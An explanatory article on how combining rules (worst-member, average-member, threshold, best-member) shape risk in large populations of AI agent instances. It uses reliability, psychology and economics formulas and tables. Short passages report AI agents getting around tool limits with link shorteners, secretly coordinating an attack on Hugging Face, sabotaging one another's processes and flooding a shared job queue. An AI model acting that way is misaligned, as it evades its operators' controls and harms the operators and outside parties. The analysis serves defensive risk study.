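# Worst-member and average-member outcomes in populations of AI agents

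## Agents, populations and shared results

Worst-member and average-member outcomes are two kinds of result that a group of AI agents can produce. A worst-member outcome is determined by the single most deviant agent. For example, if one agent out of many publishes a secret, the secret becomes public even if every other agent kept it. An average-member outcome depends on the behaviour of the group as a whole, so one bad agent among many has little effect on it. Related older concepts include series systems in engineering, which work only if every component works, and disjunctive tasks in group psychology, which a group accomplishes as soon as one member does. The distinction now matters in practice for AI because companies run a single model as hundreds or thousands of agents at once.

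### What an agent is, and what its copies share

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with other software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the parts of this software. The model plans a step towards the task. The harness, a layer of ordinary software, turns that plan into an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and feeds the outcome back to the model as new text. The model uses the outcome to plan its next step, and the loop repeats. Another layer, the scaffold, gives the model its tools and sometimes a memory. Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the defining part of an agent, so they don't count a system that answers one prompt and stops.

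An operator can run as many copies of a model as the hardware allows, all using the same weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. Each running copy, with its own context, tools and task, is an *agent instance*. The context is the text that the copy has to work from: its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. Instances of one model share any tendencies that training produced in the weights, but their contexts are separate. For example, one instance may have just opened a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it, while another has not. Tools and permissions can differ too, so one instance may be able to send email while another can only read it.

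Agents that share weights behave much alike. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model, and where these match, they act alike even when they have many options. In one of the paper's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and do not all run on Claude.

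Even two instances with the same context can behave differently, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Small differences in context add to this variation, so it makes sense to speak of a rate. A *deviant act* is an act by one instance that departs from what its operators intend, whatever the cause. The instance may have misread an instruction, an outsider may have tricked it, or training may have given it a goal that nobody wanted. The *per-agent rate*, written *p*, is the probability that one instance commits the deviant act in a given period or task.

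Deviant acts by real AI agents can be mundane. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

A *population* is all the agent instances whose actions affect one shared result. They need not know of one another, so the term is broader than "multi-agent system", which Reid and colleagues reserve for agents that can affect what the others do or know. For example, a thousand instances that never exchange a message form a population if they all hold the same password.

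### A thousand instances and one key

A hypothetical firm runs 1,000 instances of one model to sort its documents. Every instance holds the same confidential key to the firm's archive. All 1,000 vote on how to classify each document, and the majority label stands. Each instance has a 0.1% chance of deviating during the job. For simplicity, an instance that deviates always posts the key on a public web page, votes for the wrong labels and turns in worthless work.

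On average, then, one instance in the thousand deviates. How bad that is for the firm depends on which result it asks about. The key leaks with a probability of about 63%. The average output is 0.1% worse than it would have been with no deviation at all. The chance that a majority deviates, so that the wrong label wins, is practically nil. (All this assumes that the instances deviate independently of one another, which their shared weights put in doubt.)

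The three results differ so much because each has its own *combining rule*, the function that turns the members' individual behaviour into the shared result. The leak has a *worst-member structure*, meaning that one sufficiently deviant member determines the result, and the good conduct of the other 999 cannot undo it. Outside the simplified example, not every deviation would cause a leak, since an instance might misfile a contract without exposing the key.

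The quality of the output has an *average-member structure*, meaning it follows the mean of the members. The mean dilutes a rare deviation but not a common one. If every instance did its work 5% worse, the average would also be 5% worse.

The vote has a *threshold structure*, in which harm occurs only if at least *k* members deviate. With 1,000 voters and a majority rule, *k* is 501. It can be much smaller, as when a firm lets an instance delete a file only if a second instance approves, which makes *k* two for wrongful deletions.

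There is also a *best-member structure*, in which one good member is enough. Suppose someone slips a forged invoice in among the documents that all 1,000 instances read. The firm learns of the forgery if a single instance reports it to a human. A large population helps the firm here, provided that the human acts on a single report. If the firm waits until most instances agree, the structure becomes a threshold structure, and the firm may fail to act on a lone warning.

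Anthropic's experiments suggest that groups of AI agents can easily overlook facts that only some members know. Groups of four agents discussed two options, in matters such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents knew further facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

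### The structure belongs to the result

"Worst-member" and "average-member" describe results, not traits of the agents in a population. In the example, the instance that leaks the key is the same one whose vote has almost no effect among 999 others. Its weights, context and conduct are the same whether we consider the leak or the vote.

The same goes for real populations. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. A separate agent decided which finds were new and valid. The group found 266 flaws. Discovering any particular flaw was close to a best-member outcome, since only one agent had to find it and have it accepted. Keeping the flaws secret until they were repaired was a worst-member outcome. If one agent had posted an unrepaired flaw on a public site, attackers could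 have used it, whatever the other 44 did. The cost of the search was an average-member outcome because it depended on the agents' average usage, which one wasteful agent would hardly have changed.

The population can also change with the result. If the firm in the example gives the key to only ten of its instances, the population for the leak is ten, and the chance of a leak drops to about 1%, even though the model and its per-agent rate are unchanged. The population for the vote is still 1,000. A statement about how safe "the agents" are therefore leaves out much of what one needs to know unless it specifies which result is at stake and which agents can affect it.

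### How many agents are running

A thousand instances in one organisation is ordinary in 2026, at least among AI companies. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as its employees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that agent hours had first overtaken human hours only in March. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, so its agents work roughly as many hours as 20,000 full-time workers.

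OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on one difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents were supposed to work independently, but about 1,200 found one another on a secret message board, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

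Figures for ordinary businesses are less reliable. *The State of Agentic AI & Automation*, a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 businesses by the automation software company Jitterbit, reports an average of 28 deployed agents, with 40 expected a year later. The company blog ViviScape repeats a count of 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 employees at the consultancy McKinsey, up from roughly 3,000 agents less than two years before. These counts probably refer to agents that someone has set up, and a single customer-service agent, for example, can run as hundreds of instances on a busy morning.

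From conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents on parts of one job. This is a reason to be cautious about talk of swarms, but agents can share a result without coordinating. For example, 28 unconnected agents with access to the same customer database are a population with respect to a leak of that database.

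People also cannot watch everything that agents do at this scale. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Operators in that position have to judge their agents from samples, which mostly contain typical behaviour.

### Good typical behaviour as a ground for optimism

People who agree about how agents usually behave can still disagree about what to expect from a large population of them. Some expect good results on the whole, because agents mostly do what their operators intend and the rate of misbehavior per agent is therefore low. Others worry that with enough instances, even a tiny rate will produce an agent that misbehaves, and a single one may be enough to cause a bad outcome.

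Both sides could accept every number in the example of the firm. If the optimist is thinking of the vote and the pessimist is thinking of the key, both are right, and further study of the model's character will not resolve their disagreement. The optimist would be wrong to infer from a 0.1% loss of quality that the key is safe, and the pessimist would be wrong to infer from the likely leak that the classifications are worthless. Much of the dispute therefore depends on which structure the most important results have, and finding out requires studying keys, permissions and procedures as much as AI models.

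It also depends on what is at stake. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where the potential harm is minor, and a 63% chance of losing a key is not a catastrophe if the key opens nothing of value. The unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October give the optimists some support. These were deviant acts on real systems, some run by US government agencies, and the company judged the real-world impact minimal. But it had also reported cybersecurity incidents in July and September that it considered much more severe.

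The two sides could read another Anthropic experiment in opposite ways. The researchers started three instances of one model and had each of them move the same program into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the other two. Every model tested soon turned to sabotage. Instances disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes. Yet 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle at all. Someone who looks at how the runs ended sees good typical behaviour and a large improvement between models. But if one instance had wiped the only copy of the firm's data early in a run, a later truce would not have restored it.

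A large population can dilute the effect of a rare bad agent, but this doesn't help when the typical agent causes the problem. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but in one run the agents sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

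Reid and colleagues similarly warn that many instances of one design can all have the same flaw, which a workforce of employees who think independently would not. In the firm with the 1,000 instances, one oddly worded document could trigger such a flaw in every voter at once. Each agent's error rate, measured on ordinary documents, might still be 0.1%, but the chance of a wrong majority would no longer be close to zero.

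## Rules that turn members' behaviour into one result

Reliability engineers, social psychologists and economists have each classified combining rules, and they arrived at much the same rules under different names. The engineers wanted to know whether a machine will run when some of its parts have failed, the psychologists compared the performance of groups with that of their members, and the economists studied shared goods that depend on many people's effort. The names are easy to mix up because the same event can fall under opposite names, depending on whether one describes the harm or its absence.

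### Machines and their parts

In reliability theory, a combining rule is called a *structure function*. *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, a University of Oslo course text by Huseby and Dahl, defines it for a system of *n* components. Each component has a state xᵢ, which is 1 if the component works and 0 if it has failed. The structure function φ takes all *n* states and returns 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not.

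A series system, which needs every component, has the structure function

φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

A torch is a series system, since it needs its battery, its switch and its bulb. A parallel system works if at least one component works:

φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ) = max(x₁, …, xₙ).

For example, a hospital with mains power and a generator has light as long as either one works. Other systems work if at least *m* of their *n* components do, that is, if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ *m*. Engineers call these k-out-of-n systems, but the letter *m* avoids confusion with the *k* deviant members of a threshold structure. A platform that hangs from four cables, for instance, might stay up as long as any three hold. A series system has *m* = *n*, and a parallel system has *m* = 1.

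Huseby and Dahl assume that repairing a component never makes the system worse. They then prove that every such system, apart from those that always work or always fail, lies between the two extremes:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ φ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ).

A series system is therefore the most fragile way to combine a given set of components, and a parallel system is the most robust.

The engineering term *relevant* also helps to decide which agents belong to a population. A component is relevant if, in at least one situation, its own state decides whether the system works. An agent without access to a key is irrelevant to whether the key leaks. But Huseby and Dahl warn that an irrelevant component can still be important, and give the example of a capacitor that protects an electrical unit from high voltage. The machine can run without the capacitor, but the unit lasts longer with it. Similarly,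 a filter that removes malicious instructions from web pages before agents read them makes the agents that hold a key less likely to deviate, even though the filter holds no key itself.

### Groups and their tasks

The psychologist Ivan Steiner published a classification of group tasks in 1972 that researchers still use. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain that part of it concerns how a group's performance depends on its members' individual performances. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, wrote Steiner's types as formulas and applied them to teams of AI agents. If yᵢ is what member *i* contributes and Y is the group's result, the types are as follows:

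- Additive: Y = y₁ + … + yₙ. Several people pull a weight together.
- Compensatory: Y is the mean or median of the contributions. A class without a thermometer averages its guesses of the room temperature.
- Conjunctive: Y = min(y₁, …, yₙ). Climbers on one rope move as fast as the slowest of them.
- Disjunctive: Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ). A group solves a mathematical problem if its best member can.
- Discretionary: the group chooses its own rule, for instance a vote or the word of an expert.

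These formulas give a group's potential, which is what it would achieve if it combined its members' work perfectly. Real groups often fall short of it. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Social Situation* (2016) describes a study in which groups solved a puzzle about a man who buys and sells the same horse twice. Only 80% of the groups that had considered the correct answer went on to choose it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck recount a 1954 experiment with US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the right solution about a tenth of the time when the pilot had found it beforehand, but a third of the time when the low-ranking gunner had. A group of AI agents could likewise ignore the one member that spots a forged invoice.

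If a group can divide a conjunctive task among its members, it can also do better than the formula for such tasks predicts. Strong climbers can go ahead at a difficult passage, fix ropes and help the others over it. Similarly, an operator can give the riskiest step of a job to the most reliable model.

Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that their classification applies to how a system combines its members' work, not to the benchmark. The same mathematics problem is disjunctive if a checker picks out any correct answer, and compensatory if the system averages the members' answers. They also list voting as a way to carry out a disjunctive task, which is a loose use of "disjunctive" because one member with the right answer does not win a vote.

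### Shared goods and the effort behind them

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced a third set of names in 1983. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, such as a town's defences, was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer added two other rules: *weakest-link*, in which the amount depends on the smallest contribution, and *best-shot*, in which it depends on the largest. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, credit Hirshleifer with the term "social composition function", the economists' name for a combining rule.

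Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability and security depend on the effort of many programmers and administrators. Varian illustrates them with a city's walls:

- Summation (Varian's "total effort"): F = x₁ + … + xₙ. The strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' work together.
- Weakest-link: F = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The wall varies in height, and attackers come over at its lowest point.
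- Best-shot: F = max(x₁, …, xₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

The weakest-link rule is the same as a series system, and the best-shot rule is the same as a parallel one, except that xᵢ here is a person's effort, which can take any value, while an engineer's component either works or does not. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, connected the two fields by analysing series, parallel and summation systems as games in which each player would rather leave it to others to reduce the risk.

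### Keeping a secret and leaking it

Whether a group's task is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on which outcome counts as success. Suppose that *n* agents know a secret. Keeping it is a conjunctive task, or a series system in engineering terms, because every agent has to stay silent. Leaking it is a disjunctive task for the same agents, or a parallel system, because one agent is enough.

The symbols make this plain. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent *i* keeps the secret, and let yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ, so that yᵢ is 1 if the agent leaks it. Then

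secret kept = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

secret leaked = 1 − x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ = 1 − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) … (1 − yₙ) = max(y₁, …, yₙ).

Engineers call the second function the *dual* of the first. Any structure function φ has a dual, which Huseby and Dahl define as

φᴰ(y) = 1 − φ(1 − y).

Series and parallel systems are duals of each other. Taking the dual twice gives back the original function. For a structure with *n* members and threshold *k*, safety requires at least *n* − *k* + 1 good members. In the firm's vote among 1,000 agents, where *k* is 501, 500 good voters are enough to prevent a wrong result.

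The mix-up can lead to bad decisions. A secret leaks if any one agent reveals it, so leaking works as a parallel system, and each additional agent with the secret is another way for it to get out. The term "parallel system" sounds safe, though, because engineers add parallel components as backups. Hirshleifer's term "best shot" is also misleading here, because the "best shot" at leaking a secret comes from the worst-behaved agent.

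Averages do not have this problem, because the mean of the yᵢ is 1 minus the mean of the xᵢ. An average-member structure therefore has the same form from either side. The table gives both sides for each structure.

| Structure | Safety, counting good members | Harm, counting deviant members | Steiner's task type (safety / harm) | Hirshleifer's rule (safety / harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-member | Series: min(xᵢ) | Parallel: max(yᵢ) | Conjunctive / disjunctive | Weakest-link / best-shot |
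| Best-member | Parallel: max(xᵢ) | Series: min(yᵢ) | Disjunctive / conjunctive | Best-shot / weakest-link |
| Threshold | At least *n* − *k* + 1 good members | At least *k* deviant members | None; discretionary if the group chooses to vote | None |
| Average-member | Mean of the xᵢ | Mean of the yᵢ | Additive or compensatory for both | Summation for both |

Sums and means share a row because the sum is *n* times the mean when the number of members is fixed. *Let's Get Out of Here!*, a study of teams in an escape room, likewise treats members' mean ability as the best predictor of performance on an additive task. The distinction between sum and mean matters when a population grows, because doubling the number of agents doubles their total spending but leaves the average unchanged.

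The first three rows of the table are also all threshold structures. A worst-member structure has *k* equal to 1, and a best-member structure has *k* equal to *n*, since harm then requires everyone to deviate.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

Many results depend on weak members more than an average does, but not on the weakest member alone. Cornes and Hartley describe such cases with a formula that economists call a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". If all members have equal weight, it becomes the *power mean*:

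M(ρ) = ((x₁^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ sets how much the low values count. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean. The result approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as ρ rises towards plus infinity. Cornes and Hartley call goods with ρ below 1 "weaker-link" and those with ρ above 1 "better-shot".

Suppose that nine agents do perfect work, which scores 1, and a tenth does poor work, which scores 0.1. The power mean then takes these values:

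| Exponent ρ | Name of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.53 |
| Towards 0 | Geometric mean | 0.79 |
| 1 | Ordinary mean | 0.91 |
| 10 | (no common name) | 0.99 |
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 1.00 |

The same ten agents can therefore produce a result anywhere from 0.10 to 1.00, depending on the rule. If the tenth agent's work scored 0 instead, every rule with an exponent of zero or less would give 0, so one complete failure can reduce the result to 0 even under a rule much less strict than taking the minimum.

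The economist Michael Kremer described a harsher rule. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, takes the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, production consists of *n* tasks, and a worker's skill qᵢ is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. Expected output is

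E(y) = K^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB,

where K is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone does perfect work. The important part is the product in the middle. If ten workers each have a skill of 0.95, every power mean of their skills is 0.95, including the minimum. Their product is only about 0.60. When each member simply works or fails, the product and the minimum are the same, as in a series system. When members can be slightly flawed, the product is lower, because the small flaws add up.

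In Kremer's model, a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity, for instance by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers achieve as much as one excellent worker. AI agents can face both kinds of job in the same firm. More copies of a mediocre model may help to sort a pile of documents, but they won't make a long chain of dependent steps more reliable.

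In Kremer's model, a skill qᵢ of 0.95 can mean that a worker always delivers 95% of the value, or that the worker is perfect 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise. The model treats these alike because its firms care only about expected output. They are very different for an agent keeping a secret, because a slightly untidy report leaks nothing, while a complete failure could reveal the secret.

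### How many deviants, and can anyone undo the harm?

One can find the structure of a real result by working out the smallest number of members that would have to deviate to change it, and whether good behaviour afterwards could undo the change. Reversibility matters because a structure function describes a single moment, while agents act over time. If one agent takes a website offline, another can restore it, but a secret is safe at the end of the year only if every agent kept it every day. When a change cannot be undone, the minimum in effect covers moments as well as members, so one agent that does a thousand risky tasks resembles a thousand agents that do one each.

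One agent is enough to leak a key. The firm can then change the lock so that the key no longer works, but it cannot take back documents that someone has already copied.

Deleting a file takes two agents if a second agent must approve the deletion and neither can get around the procedure. If the firm keeps a backup that the agents can't reach, it can restore the file. Without a backup, the deletion is as permanent as a leak, although it is harder to bring about.

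An average dilutes a rare deviation only if something limits how far each member can move it. Suppose 1,000 agents normally spend $10 each on computing and the firm has a budget of $15,000. If no agent can spend more than $20, it takes 501 agents at the limit to exceed the budget. Without a cap, one agent could spend a million dollars and raise the average from $10 to about $1,010. Adding the cap changes a worst-member structure into a threshold structure, even though the agents stay the same.

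A shared codebase is harder, because it combines several rules. Fortuna and Bertalanič classify software work on a whole code repository as conjunctive if one models it as a strict pipeline, since an error at any stage can spoil the outcome. Review changes this. Suppose that 500 agents each write one change to a program, and 500 others each review one of those changes. Let aⱼ be 1 if the author of change *j* behaves as intended, and rⱼ be 1 if its reviewer does. If a good reviewer always catches a harmful change, the program is safe when

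max(a₁, r₁) · max(a₂, r₂) · … · max(a₅₀₀, r₅₀₀) = 1.

This is a series system made of parallel pairs. Harm requires at least two deviants, and they must be the author and the reviewer of the same change. If exactly two of the 1,000 agents deviate at random, the chance that they form such a pair is 1 in 999. The chance is higher if authors can pick their reviewers, or if the same flaw affects both agents. If one agent is allowed to skip review, that agent can cause harm alone.

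Huseby and Dahl prove that backing up each component of a system is never worse than backing up the whole system. Suppose the firm has two separate teams each write the whole program, then uses whichever version works. If one team makes a mistake in the first change and the other makes a mistake in the second, both versions are faulty. If the firm had backed up each change separately, it could have combined the correct halves.

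In another version of Kremer's model, workers finish one stage before the next begins and can catch mistakes in between. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The most skilled workers belong at the later stages, because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. For a codebase, this is a reason to put the most reliable reviewer on the last check before release. The firm can usually reverse a bad change before release, but afterwards the change may already have damaged customers' data.

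Other results in the same codebase follow different rules. The code's readability depends roughly on the average author. If agents publish their drafts before anyone reviews them, one agent that includes a password in its draft is enough to cause a leak.

A codebase can break even when no agent deviates. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists consistency conflicts among the problems that teams of AI agents share with networks of computers. One agent might rename a function while another adds code that uses the old name. Each change is correct on its own, and a reviewer who sees only one of them has no reason to reject it. The structure functions of reliability theory cannot represent this kind of failure, because in any working design the system works when all its components do. The number of deviant agents is therefore a poor guide to failures caused by conflicts between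 well-behaved agents' actions.

### Formulas without the incentives

Hirshleifer and Varian studied why people contribute to a shared good, and that part of their work may not apply to AI agents. In Varian's model, each person chooses an effort xᵢ to maximise

P(F) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ,

where F is the combined effort, P(F) is the probability that the system works, vᵢ is what a working system is worth to that person, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. Under summation, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level, because nobody gains by doing more. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested such predictions on human subjects. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link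 rule and the most under best-shot, and the experiments strongly confirmed this when the subjects moved in turn.

The economic results assume that people weigh effort against benefit. An agent that leaks a key because a web page tricked it has not done this, so applying the results to such agents can be badly misleading. For example, Varian shows that a weakest-link system of identical people is equally reliable however many there are. The people in his model all choose the same effort and never slip by accident, but identical copies of an AI model can behave differently by chance. His result therefore doesn't show that it is harmless to give a secret to more copies of the same model.

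Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow if people's costs differ. The person with the highest cost sets the system's reliability, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a high cost. This reasoning carries over better to AI agents, with an agent's tendency to deviate taking the place of a person's cost.

AI agents may respond to something like incentives. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were competing for limited capacity, much as people overuse a shared resource. Only experiments on AI agents can show whether they also do less when they expect others to do the work, because results from human volunteers can at most suggest what to test.

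## How numbers and shared causes change the odds

A combining rule determines how many deviant members it takes to cause harm. The likelihood of harm depends on the size of the population, the per-agent rate of deviation, and whether members tend to deviate on the same occasions. When they do, a leak becomes less likely and a wrong majority more likely, at the same per-agent rate.

### From ten instances to a million

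Suppose that each of *n* instances deviates with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One instance behaves as intended with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so all *n* behave with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and

P(at least one deviant) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of the firm's 1,000 instances has a 0.1% chance of leaking the key, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one does.

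When *np* is well below 1, the formula gives a result close to *np*. With 100 instances, for example, *np* is 10% and the exact chance is 9.5%. The product *np* is also the expected number of deviants, so it counts a job with two deviants twice and overstates the chance of a leak. At 1,000 instances, it gives 100% instead of 63%. It is still an upper limit on that chance, even if the instances are not independent.

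Reliability therefore has to rise in proportion to population size to keep the same risk. A firm that goes from 1,000 instances to a million has to make each one 1,000 times more reliable. To hold the chance of a leak at 1% with a million instances, it would need a per-agent leak rate of about 1 in 100 million.

For a threshold structure, one adds up the chances of every number of deviants from *k* upwards:

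P(at least *k* deviants) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), for *j* from *k* to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. With *k* = 1 the sum equals the formula for a leak. For a majority vote, *k* is just over half of *n*. The table shows both results at a per-agent rate of 0.1%.

| Instances | Expected deviants | At least one deviates | A majority deviates |
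|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% | about 2 × 10^−16 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | about 10^−124 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | about 10^−1,204 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | about 10^−11,997 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | practically certain | below 10^−1,000,000 |

A larger group makes a majority vote more reliable because the share of deviants settles closer to 0.1%, far below one half. Adding agents helps only if each agent's rate of deviance is below one half. If each voter were wrong 60% of the time, a group of ten would reach a wrong majority 63% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost always would.

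A threshold also has to grow with the population to remain protective. Suppose harm requires any five deviants. The chance of having at least five is 0.4% among 1,000 instances but 97% among 10,000. If the firm adds agents without raising the threshold, a safeguard that seemed to rule out accidents can become close to a worst-member structure.

### How bad the worst one is

So far, every deviation has done the same harm. In practice an instance may misfile one contract or publish the whole archive, and a larger population is likely to contain a more serious case. Let F(x) be the probability that one instance does harm of at most x. Then

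P(worst of *n* is at most x) = F(x)^*n*.

This is the leak formula with "harm greater than x" as the deviant act. How fast the worst case grows depends on how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger.

If severity follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes adult height, the worst case grows slowly with the number of draws. The most severe of ten draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to about 3.2 for 1,000 draws and about 4.9 for a million. Similarly, the tallest person in a big city is not much taller than the tallest in a small town.

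Wealth behaves differently and is usually modeled with a Pareto distribution. If harm follows one with an exponent of 2 and a minimum severity of 1, the chance of exceeding severity x is 1/x², so harm twice as large is only four times as rare. The worst of 1,000 draws averages about 56, and the worst of a million about 1,770. Making the population 1,000 times larger therefore raises the average worst case about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000.

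The average severity in this Pareto example stays at 2 however many instances there are. Even the worst of a million draws typically makes up only about 0.1% of the total harm, so it barely changes the average. With an exponent of 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, and one member can largely determine the average. A cap on what each agent can do then matters more than the average agent's conduct, as with the uncapped computing budget.

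The worst cases are rare, so it is hard to forecast from data which kind of tail real agents have. Permissions can rule out some of these cases in advance. For example, an agent that can only read the archive can't delete it, however badly it behaves.

### Failures with a common cause

The calculations for the leak and the vote assume that deviations are independent. Engineers learned to distrust this assumption in systems with backups. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture notes for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen call two items positively dependent when they fail together more often than the product of their failure rates. Learning that one has failed then makes it more likely that the other has too. *Positive association* is a stricter version of this idea for whole groups. It requires any two quantities that never fall as more members fail,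 such as the number of failures in each of two departments, not to tend to move in opposite directions.

Rausand and Lundteigen split a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to that root cause. In the firm, the root cause might be an instruction an attacker hid in a document, and the coupling factors would be that all instances share the same weights and read that document. The firm can remove such instructions or stop giving every instance the same documents. Engineers distinguish common causes from cascades, in which one member's failure causes the next.

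The simplest model of common causes is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each member's failures comes from a shared event that makes every member fail at once. The other failures are independent. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied it to language models that vote on an answer. For members with the same per-agent rate *p*, the calculation has three steps:

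- The shared event happens with probability *c* = β*p*, and then all *n* members deviate.
- Otherwise each member deviates independently with probability *q* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). This keeps each member's overall rate at *p*.
- The chance of at least one deviant is therefore 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.5, the shared event has a probability of 0.05%, and *q* is about the same. The chance that all 1,000 instances keep the key is 0.9995 × 0.606, or about 61%, so the chance of a leak is 39%. A majority deviates only if the shared event happens, so the chance of a majority deviating is 0.05%.

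The all-or-nothing event is a strong assumption. A shared cause might instead give each instance an independent 40% chance of deviating. About 400 of the 1,000 voters would then be wrong, so the majority would almost certainly be right, but the key would still leak.

### Why correlation helps the secret and hurts the vote

The next table extends the example to other thresholds. Each agent's failure rate stays at 0.1%, and only the share of failures with a common cause changes.

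| Deviants needed for harm | Independent (β = 0) | Half shared (β = 0.5) | Perfectly correlated (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a leak) | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 501 (a majority) | practically nil | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The expected number of deviants is one per job in all three columns. If the instances are independent, most jobs have at least one deviant. If they are perfectly correlated, 999 jobs in 1,000 have none, and the remaining job has 1,000. A secret is lost whether one instance leaks it or all of them do, so correlation reduces the number of jobs with a leak. When the instances vote, the others can outvote a few scattered deviants, but the vote fails in the job where all 1,000 deviate.

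Two agents are enough to show the algebra. If each deviates with probability *p*, and Cov is the covariance of their deviations, which is positive when they tend to deviate together, then

P(both deviate) = *p*² + Cov

P(neither deviates) = (1 − *p*)² + Cov.

The same term makes a joint failure more likely and a leak less likely by exactly the same amount, because a leak requires at least one agent to deviate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for series systems of any length. It concludes that multiplying the parts' reliabilities gives a cautious estimate for a series system with positive dependence, but one that is too optimistic for backups.

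*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) gives a more general theorem. Positively associated errors reduce the expected harm when the damage overlaps, so that each further error adds less harm than the last. They increase it when the damage compounds, so that each further error adds more. In the paper's example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If either error is enough to ruin a task, the task fails 36% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If it takes both errors to ruin the task, sharing them raises the failure rate from 4% to 20%.

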